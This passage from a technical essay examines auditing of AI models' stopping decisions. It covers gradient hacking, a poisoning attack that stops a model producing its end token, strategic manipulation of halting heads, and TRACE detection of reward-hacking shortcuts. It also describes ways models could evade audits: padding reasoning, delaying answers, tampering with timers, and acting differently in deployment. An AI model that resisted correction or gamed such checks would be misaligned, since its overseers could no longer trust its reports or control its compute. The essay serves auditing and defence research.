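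A model might also resist correction by influencing the updates to its own weights, which alignment researchers call gradient hacking. Kowalski and colleagues mention this as a possible use of activation control, since training calculates the updates from activations. The speed-and-simplicity post suggests that a deceptive program under a speed penalty might need gradient hacking, because training would otherwise tend to remove its goal.

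A simple model shows what this would take. Let m, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the manipulation, and suppose the extra steps add 0.02m to the loss. Training then reduces m. To resist, the model could make its answers worse whenever m fell below 1, so that

loss = base loss + 0.02m + k(1 − m)

where k is the strength of this self-punishment. The slope with respect to m is 0.02 − k. If k is greater than 0.02, training pushes m up to 1 and holds it there, even though the loss would be lower without any of this behaviour.

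However, training also acts on k, and the slope with respect to k is 1 − m. At m = 1 the slope is zero, so training does not change the self-punishment. If random variation in training keeps m at 0.9 on average, the slope is 0.1, and training gradually reduces k. Once k falls below 0.02, training starts to remove the manipulation too. This kind of gradient hacking is conceivable but quite fragile. The model would also somehow have to set up the self-punishment before training removed the manipulation.

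A behaviour can more easily survive training that never triggers it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes attackers who poisoned less than 1% of a language model's training data so that a trigger made the model keep writing without producing its end token. The attack succeeded 100% of the time and survived later safety training. That later training probably didn't include the trigger, so it would not have penalised the behaviour. A halting strategy that appeared only in unusual situations might survive in the same way. But training would not reward it either, so something else would have to create it, as the attackers did here.

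Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, because it learns only from the behaviour it samples. If a model almost never stops early, training provides little evidence about whether an early stop would have earned more reward. Designers can reduce this risk by making the model stop at random steps during some of its training.

### The experiment that would test it

A limited search found no published demonstration of a model deliberately manipulating its own learned halting head, though one may exist. The evidence from other systems is indirect because it concerns outside attackers, probes that don't control stopping, or idealized programs.

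Researchers could test this directly with a looped model that takes up to four steps on arithmetic problems of known difficulty. They would first fit a halting head to stop when another step would add less than a chosen amount of accuracy, and then freeze it. Next, they would train the rest of the model with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for steps. Any extra step that helped would then increase the model's reward, but the frozen head would tend to stop it sooner. The prompt would state the exit threshold, which would vary between problems.

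Longer runs alone would show only that training had found states on which the head works poorly. To test whether the model was acting on the rule, the researchers could state a threshold that they had left out of training, while keeping the real one fixed. To reach step four, the model must keep the head's output at each of the first three steps below about 0.54 under a 90% rule, or about 0.21 under a 50% rule. If suppressing the signal makes the answers slightly worse, a model that uses the rule should suppress it only as far as the stated threshold requires.

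| Test | A habit from training | Strategic manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states 50% instead of 90% | The head's output stays the same | The output falls below about 0.21 |
| Extra steps can't improve the answer | The model still runs long | The model lets itself stop |
| Researchers alter the internal representation of the threshold | Stopping times stay the same | Stopping times change to match |

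The number in the prompt might affect the head for an unrelated reason, so a control group should receive the same number with another meaning, such as a temperature. A second version of the experiment would continue training the head with a penalty on steps. If this training soon removed the effect, that would be good evidence that joint training protects against this kind of manipulation.

Researchers could also run a test that needs far fewer resources. They could have one of Ouro's reasoning models repeat a fixed text, show it its own gate's output after each turn, and ask it to lower that number. This is Baldelli and colleagues' method with the gate's output in place of a probe's. Success would show that the model can change its halting signal when asked, but not that it would do so without being asked.

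## What would an audit of stopping decisions have to check?

The main experiment proposed in the last section needs a model trained for the purpose, but an auditor usually gets a finished model and has to work out why it runs for as long as it does. Six tests can help. Four measure what the extra steps are worth: logging, forced exits, random reassignment and comparison with a simple rule. To find out why the model runs those steps, the auditor also has to change the model's incentives and examine the steps.

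### Test 1: Log the exits and all three step counts

For every input, the auditor records how many steps the halting head predicted, how many the model took before exiting and how many the hardware ran, along with a measure of difficulty fixed in advance. This requires access to the halting head's output, the exit rule and the software that groups inputs into batches. For a reasoning model, the log should cover thinking tokens, answer tokens and tool calls, because training can shift text from one to another.

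If easy and hard inputs have the same exit distribution, the halting is probably degenerate. When an input uses a different number of steps than predicted, the likely cause is the exit rule. Batching is the likely cause of a gap between the steps an input used and the steps the hardware ran for it. Together, the exit rule and batching explained most of the apparent overrun in Apple's looped models.

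An audit would have to check the slowest runs as well as the average, because occasional overruns could be hard to see in an average. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. A fixed token limit cut the average response time to 60% of the time full reasoning took, and a learned stopping rule cut it to 65%. The slowest requests differed more. One in ten took longer than 48 seconds with the limit, 63 seconds with the rule and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

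The log doesn't show whether the steps were worth running.

### Test 2: Force exits before and after the chosen stop

The auditor makes the model answer earlier and later than it chose to, and compares the answers. Dong and colleagues do this with reasoning models by cutting off the thinking after a set number of tokens, closing the thinking section and asking for a final answer.

One of their questions gives the ratio of two people's ages as 7 to 11 and the total as 162, and asks how old the elder will be in ten years. The answer is 109. Qwen3-32B thought for 1,060 tokens, and these were its forced answers along the way:

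| Thinking tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer of 99 is the elder's present age. The model had the right answer by token 512 and spent the rest of its thinking confirming it.

A single question can't show whether such confirmation is worthwhile, because on other questions the second half may correct a mistake. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 cases and compares the answer at the chosen stop with the answer two steps earlier. The extra steps correct 12 answers and break 10. The net gain is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, and its standard error is

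√(12 + 10 − (12 − 10)² / 1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.0047

or 0.47 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about −0.7 to +1.1 points.

Whether the two steps are wasteful depends on how large an accuracy gain would justify their compute. If the threshold is 2 points, the whole interval for the gain lies below it, so the steps are wasteful on average. If the threshold is half a point, 1,000 cases are too few to decide. Distinguishing a gain of 0.2 points from zero would take about 21,000 cases, assuming the same rate of changed answers.

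The net change in accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed. Dong and colleagues define lost-correct risk as the share of questions that full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong. Here it is 1.2%, six times the net loss in accuracy. An auditor should report both figures, since a user who loses a correct answer isn't helped by another user's gain.

This test can show waste but not whether it was deliberate, because a badly fitted head, a reward for length and deliberate manipulation could all produce the same 12 corrections and 10 errors. The test can also miss waste if joint training has made the early answers worse than they needed to be, as it did in Popescu and colleagues' models.

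How the auditor asks for the answer also matters. On GSM8K, two small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 closed their thinking after fewer than 200 tokens on average and worked out the solution in their answer instead. When Dong and colleagues forced a short answer at the end of the thinking, these models were 6 and 13 points less accurate than when they answered freely. An auditor who forced only short answers would miss much of this computation.

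### Test 3: Give the same depths to random inputs

A good test for degenerate halting is to shuffle the step counts among the questions and force the model to stop at the reassigned counts. Suppose 80 of 100 questions need one step and the other 20 need four. If the halting head gives each question the steps it needs, the model averages 1.6 steps and answers all 100 correctly. After the shuffle, each hard question has only a 20% chance of getting four steps, so about 16 of them fail and accuracy drops to 84%. If the head gives every question the same number of steps, shuffling leaves the counts unchanged and accuracy doesn't drop.

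The auditor needs to be able to force any depth and to run enough shuffles to see how much accuracy varies by chance. The auditor should also shuffle at the level where the model decides when to stop, whether per token or per question.

A head can pass the shuffling test while using many more steps than it needs. If it ran three steps on each easy question and four on each hard one, it would use 320 steps where 160 were enough, yet shuffling would still lower its score by 16 points. A model that deliberately used extra steps where they helped most would also pass.

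### Test 4: Compare with a rule that needs no training

A convergence rule stops when the answer or the internal state has almost stopped changing. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tried one that compares each layer's state with the previous layer's. The auditor adjusts such a rule to match the learned head's accuracy, then compares how many steps each takes. If the simple rule needs far fewer, the head is probably continuing after the answer has settled. A simple rule can be a strong baseline. In Pagadala's comparison, an untrained rule saved almost as much as a trained probe.

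Stopping when forced answers agree can also work poorly. On the question about ages, a rule requiring two matching answers in a row would stop at token 128 with the wrong answer. A rule requiring three would continue to token 1,024, when only 36 tokens of thinking remained. A fixed limit of 512 tokens for every question would have given the right answer to this one in half as many tokens.

Dong and colleagues compared methods on 15 combinations of model and task, choosing each threshold to keep the risk of losing a correct answer below 5%. The convergence rule saved less than a fixed token limit in 14 of them. A model's answer sometimes settles on a mistake that further thinking would correct, so the rule needs a cautious threshold and stops few questions early. A head that beats a convergence rule may therefore still be wasteful, and the auditor should compare it with a fixed limit too.

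*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a convergence rule treats a stable answer the same way whether it is stable because it is right or because the model is stuck. Stopping makes sense in both cases, but the stuck model has failed at the task.

### Test 5: Change the incentives and hold the task fixed

The auditor gives the model the same questions but randomly varies what it tells the model about the budget, the penalty for each step, or how the answer will be used. The real limits stay the same. The auditor then checks whether the stopping time changes.

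A change in when a model stops isn't suspicious by itself, so an audit has to check whether the change fits the task. In the four-step example from the beginning, raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.06 per step changes the net values to 0.54, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.57, so the best stopping point moves from step three to step two. A model that stops earlier when the penalty is higher is behaving sensibly.

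| Statement in the prompt | Sensible response | Response that needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Each step now costs more | Stop earlier, or at the same step | Run longer |
| A wrong answer now costs more | Run longer where later steps help | Run longer where they don't |
| Nobody is counting the steps, but the price still applies | No change | Run longer |
| The answer will be deleted unread | Stop at once | Run longer |

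The auditor also needs control prompts that are worded similarly but have nothing to do with the incentives. For agents, the auditor should compare histories at the same action, as Zhang and colleagues do in their time-matched contrast.

If the model's stopping point doesn't change, that is weaker evidence. The reasoning models that took exams on a shared budget hardly responded to the points at stake. A model might also respond only to a condition the auditor never tried, or identify an odd prompt as a test. If the auditor can retrain the model, changing the actual reward is much more informative.

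### Test 6: Check what the extra steps compute

Forced exits measure the effect of extra steps on the current answer. The steps could also produce something the model uses later, such as a plan for the next thousand tokens. To check, the auditor can replace the states from the extra steps with states from an earlier step and see whether the later text changes.

Schuster and colleagues ran a version of this for another purpose. When a token exits early, later tokens lack its states from the skipped layers, so they copied its last computed state to those layers. To isolate the effect of copying, they made each token exit at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's, so any change in the text had to come from the copied states. An eight-layer summarizing model needed an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 38.32 to 38.24.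 The upper layers had evidently stored very little that later tokens needed. A large drop would have suggested that those layers were doing more than choosing the current word.

The swap has to copy the states to the skipped layers and let each layer compute its own keys and values. When the researchers copied the keys and values directly, the score fell to 23.02. An auditor who did the same might wrongly conclude that the extra layers held something essential.

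Even a real drop would show only that the steps are useful, not that the model acts on a representation of the stopping rule.

### Can a detector of too little effort find too much?

An auditor can read a reasoning model's extra steps, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method for finding models that take a hidden shortcut and then write plausible reasoning to go with it.

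TRACE cuts a model's reasoning off at various percentages of its length, forces an answer at each point, and plots the average reward. The score is the area under this curve. If forced answers earn full reward from 10% of the reasoning onward and nothing before, the score is 0.9. If they earn it only in the last 10%, the score is 0.1. TRACE flags a response when its score exceeds the same model's average before reinforcement learning. The models were trained on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number.

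In one test, the researchers mixed responses to problems with and without a leaked answer. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, with a maximum of 1. TRACE reached nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on code. A larger language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7 on maths and less than 0.1 on code. Reasoning length did not separate the models that took shortcuts from those that didn't, so a token count would have missed them. The loopholes were artificial, and real ones may be subtler.

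TRACE is designed to detect too little effort, and a low score doesn't indicate too much. It means that the model needed most of its reasoning to earn the reward. Continuing to reason after reaching the answer raises the score, just as a shortcut does. A model that honestly solves a problem in the first 10% of its reasoning and then checks the answer at length also scores 0.9. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest measuring how much scores are inflated on clean questions before and after training.

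An auditor looking for overruns should therefore start with the same high scores and rule out shortcuts. The TRACE experiments include a way to check for copying from a leaked answer, which is to replace that answer with a wrong one. If the model's answer becomes wrong too, the model was copying. If its answer stays right, the model probably solved the problem early and kept reasoning.

Auditors also have to convert the score from a percentage to tokens. A model that settles at token 100 of 1,000 and one that settles at token 1,000 of 10,000 both score 0.9, but the first ran only 900 more tokens after settling and the second ran 9,000. *Conformal Thinking* measures waste more directly, as the number of steps after the first correct answer divided by the maximum allowed. On the question about ages, that is 548 tokens, or 6.7% of a limit of 8,192. This measure counts a lucky early guess as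 a solution, so it overstates waste on multiple-choice questions.

An audit shouldn't rely on these scores if the model has been trained against them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach a model to produce its hacked answer only after the full reasoning, although they haven't tested this. If a model learned to hold back a correct answer in the same way, its extra steps would look necessary in tests 2 and 4.

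### Exit thresholds with a guarantee

Designers can also choose an exit threshold so that it carries a statistical guarantee. Schuster and colleagues did this for language models with a method called CALM. They begin with the strictest threshold and use a set of calibration prompts to test whether the early-exit output stays close enough to the full model's. They loosen the threshold step by step until a test fails, then keep the last one that passed. If none passes, the model never exits early. The guarantee is

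P( E[D(early output, full output)] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

where D measures the difference between the two outputs, δ is the average difference that the designers permit, and ε is the chance of being misled by an unlucky calibration set. With ε at 0.05, the procedure keeps its promise for at least 95% of calibration sets.

The arithmetic is simplest in Dong and colleagues' version, which counts lost questions. Suppose the limit is 5% and there are 100 calibration questions. A threshold that really lost 5% of questions would lose at most one of the 100 only 3.7% of the time, so a threshold with one loss passes. It would lose at most two 11.8% of the time, so a threshold with two losses fails. With fewer than 59 calibration questions, even a threshold with no losses fails.

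Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, obtained larger savings by assuming that later exits are better on average. With 100 calibration images and a 5% limit, image classifiers ran about 46% fewer layers under a guarantee like CALM's, and about 61% fewer under a weaker guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. The assumption about later exits isn't always safe. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports many models and datasets where the risk does not fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter, so it uses the same kind of test as CALM, which doesn't require a steady fall.

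These guarantees cover the quality lost by stopping early but place no limit on compute, so a model can satisfy them while running too long. A model that never exits early satisfies them perfectly.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) bases its guarantee on length instead. It uses the lengths of calibration runs to set a hard limit, so that the chance of cutting off reasoning on a well-posed question stays below a chosen level. With 99 calibration runs and a level of 5%, the limit would be the 95th-shortest length. But the model itself produces those runs, so if it padded each one to twice the necessary length, the limit would double too.

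### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these guarantees assume that the model gets the same kind of cases in deployment as in calibration and handles them the same way. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that when this assumption fails, the average risk in deployment is at most α + d, where α is the guaranteed average risk and d is a distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. For example, if 10% of cases turn out differently in deployment, a 5% limit on risk rises to 15%.

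If the model generates its answers in the same way in both settings and only the mix of questions changes, the distance between the two mixes limits d. But if the model behaves differently once deployed, d could be as large as 1 even with identical questions, and the bound would then be useless.

An ordinary change of task can make a stopping rule exceed its loss limit. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark and used them on another, in 44 combinations. The learned rule and the fixed token limit each exceeded the 5% loss limit in 18 combinations, with worst losses of 45.0% and 50.8% of all questions, respectively. Most failures came when the calibration task needed less thinking than the new one. When it needed more, the rules usually stayed within the loss limit but allowed unnecessary thinking. A token limit calibrated on a task with longer reasoning saved 6.7% on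 average, compared with 24.3% for one calibrated on the new task itself. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below the limit in every combination.

Normal operation doesn't reveal such failures, because a model that stops early never produces the answer needed for comparison. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a related result for systems that release some outputs and withhold others. If the system learns about errors only on the outputs it releases, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary change. In that study, standard methods missed their target in 14 of 16 transfers. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld outputs missed none, but it had to withhold outputs it couldn't certify.

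An auditor can check stopping decisions by running full reasoning on a labelled sample of real requests. The auditor should draw the sample after the model has stopped, so that nothing in a request could reveal whether it will be checked. Running full reasoning uses extra compute on every sampled request.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) avoids calibration. It keeps a running total of evidence as the model reasons, and that total rarely becomes large if stopping would be a mistake. At an error level of 5%, for example, the standard inequality behind such methods gives at most a 5% chance that the total ever reaches 20 when the hypothesis under test is true. But this guarantee applies to the model's confidence signal, so it would be little help if that confidence stopped tracking whether the model was right.

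### Designs that need less auditing

The simplest safeguard is a hard cap in software the model can't edit. Across Dong and colleagues' 15 combinations, a fixed token limit saved an average of 20.5% of tokens, nearly as much as the learned rule's 22.7%. A cap works badly when a few questions need much more thinking than the rest. For one in ten of their correct answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 models settled on the answer only after roughly 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A cap high enough to allow for these saved less than 5%. A model can also pad its thinking up to the cap, so a cap limits the damage from gaming without preventing it.

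*Conformal Thinking* adds a lower threshold that ends a run when the model's confidence isn't rising fast enough. This would stop many long runs on hopeless questions, but it will sometimes cut off a question the model would have solved. The threshold also relies on the model's own confidence, so a model could in principle extend its run by letting that confidence rise slowly.

#### A controller outside the model

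A separate program can decide how much computation each input gets. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) predicts the reward a model would earn on each input at different computation budgets, then allocates more computation where the predicted gain is largest. This method cut computation by up to 50% without reducing quality. As with the enforced stopping rule for search agents, the model no longer makes the final decision.

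A model can still influence the stopping decision if the controller learns from the model's behaviour. The learned rule in Dong and colleagues' tests is a small classifier outside the model, but it uses the model's forced answers, its confidence in them and how often it writes words such as "wait". The classifier also needs labelled examples. In the settings where the rule did better than a fixed limit, it took about 2,200 to 5,200 requests for the tokens saved relative to that limit to match those used to generate the examples. This count excludes the work of finding the correct answers.

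#### A head trained on a frozen model

Schuster and colleagues trained their exit classifier after freezing every other part of the model, which protects the classifier from gaming until someone trains the model further. The classifier is a single linear unit that predicts whether a layer's top choice matches the final layer's. The drawback is a weaker signal. On news summaries, at one setting of the guarantee, the classifier used an average of 7.16 of eight layers, while a rule based on the gap between the top two words used 5.73.

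Dong and colleagues also fitted a linear head to a frozen Qwen3-8B. The head saved 14.1% of tokens on a set of maths problems, about the same as a fixed limit and much less than the 25.2% saved by the classifier that reads forced answers. A stronger head might do better.

#### A price on total compute

If training penalizes steps but not other computation, the model can shift work from steps to that other computation. Penalizing total computation prevents this, but it is hard to decide what the total should include. In Schuster and colleagues' news test, the stopping rule that used the fewest layers had to score the whole vocabulary at every layer. It cut the number of layers by 28% and ran 1.4 times as fast, but used more than twice as many arithmetic operations in the part of the model that writes the text. Whether it saved compute depends on whether the designers count layers, time or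 operations.

The total should also include the computation that the stopping rule itself uses. On GSM8K, Dong and colleagues' learned rule saved 50.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens when each forced answer could reuse stored computation. If a provider charged for resending the earlier text at a quarter of the price of new text, the rule saved nothing, while the fixed limit still saved 23.6%. Penalizing a model for all the computation it uses therefore requires detailed accounting, and too high a penalty will make the model stop too early, as the plain length penalties did.

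#### Clocks and meters the model cannot reach

The GPU agents could replace timing functions because their code ran alongside the timer. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI-written programs on Huawei's Ascend chips that lets the evaluator control the timing. The benchmark runs each task in a fresh process, rejects runs that tamper with the timer, and gives no credit for speed unless it can trace the work to the submitted program.

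It also calculates the shortest time physically possible for each case and scores a program by

score = (baseline − limit) / ((measured − limit) + (baseline − limit))

Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the calculated hardware limit is 4 milliseconds. A program that takes 10 milliseconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 milliseconds scores 1. A measured time of 1 millisecond scores 2, and the benchmark flags it for review because either the measurement or the calculated limit must be wrong. A false reading of 5 milliseconds would score 0.86 and raise no flag, so a protected clock is still needed alongside this check.

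The protection has drawbacks. The benchmark restricts programs that use several queues at once because it can't yet monitor every queue reliably. Precompiled code needs manual review, and some defences need dedicated machines. The protection will also disadvantage some programs that are fast without cheating.

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements that are harder to fake. It puts each generated program back into the AI framework it was written for, then tests the accuracy and speed of the whole system. Faking the time of one component gains nothing if the whole system runs no faster. Such tests are laborious to build, and the researchers examined about 2,000 proposed code changes by hand to obtain 31 tasks. Timing the whole system can also miss a small real improvement in one part.

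Operators of looped models could have the scheduler count steps and check the count against time on the chip. If a step normally takes 2 milliseconds, a token that occupies the chip for 8 milliseconds but is recorded as one step needs investigation. Operators would then check the model's own report of its effort instead of relying on it when charging the model.

### What each kind of failure would look like

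The table covers models that run too long. If a degenerate halting head always stopped at once, the model would instead perform clearly better when the auditor forced it to exit later.

| Test | Degenerate halting | Reward hacking | Strategic manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log exits and step counts | Same exit distribution for easy and hard inputs | Long runs wherever training rewarded them | Long runs, possibly only under some conditions |
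| 2. Force exits | Late steps add little, unless training neglected the early ones | Late steps raise the measured reward but not the intended quality | Late steps bring some benefit, but less than the designers' price for them |
| 3. Shuffle the depths | Accuracy barely changes | Accuracy may fall, depending on what training rewarded | Accuracy falls if the model directs steps to where they help |
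| 4. Compare with a convergence rule and a fixed limit | A simple rule often matches the accuracy with fewer steps | A simple rule matches the intended quality with fewer steps | A simple rule may save steps, unless the model also delays its answer |
| 5. Change the incentives | Statements in the prompt have no effect | Statements have little effect, but retraining without the reward shortens the runs | Stopping times follow the stated rule, even when the real one stays fixed |
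| 6. Examine the extra steps | Idle steps or small refinements of a settled answer | Repetition, padding or whatever else the reward counted | A representation of the stopping rule, which moves the stop when altered |
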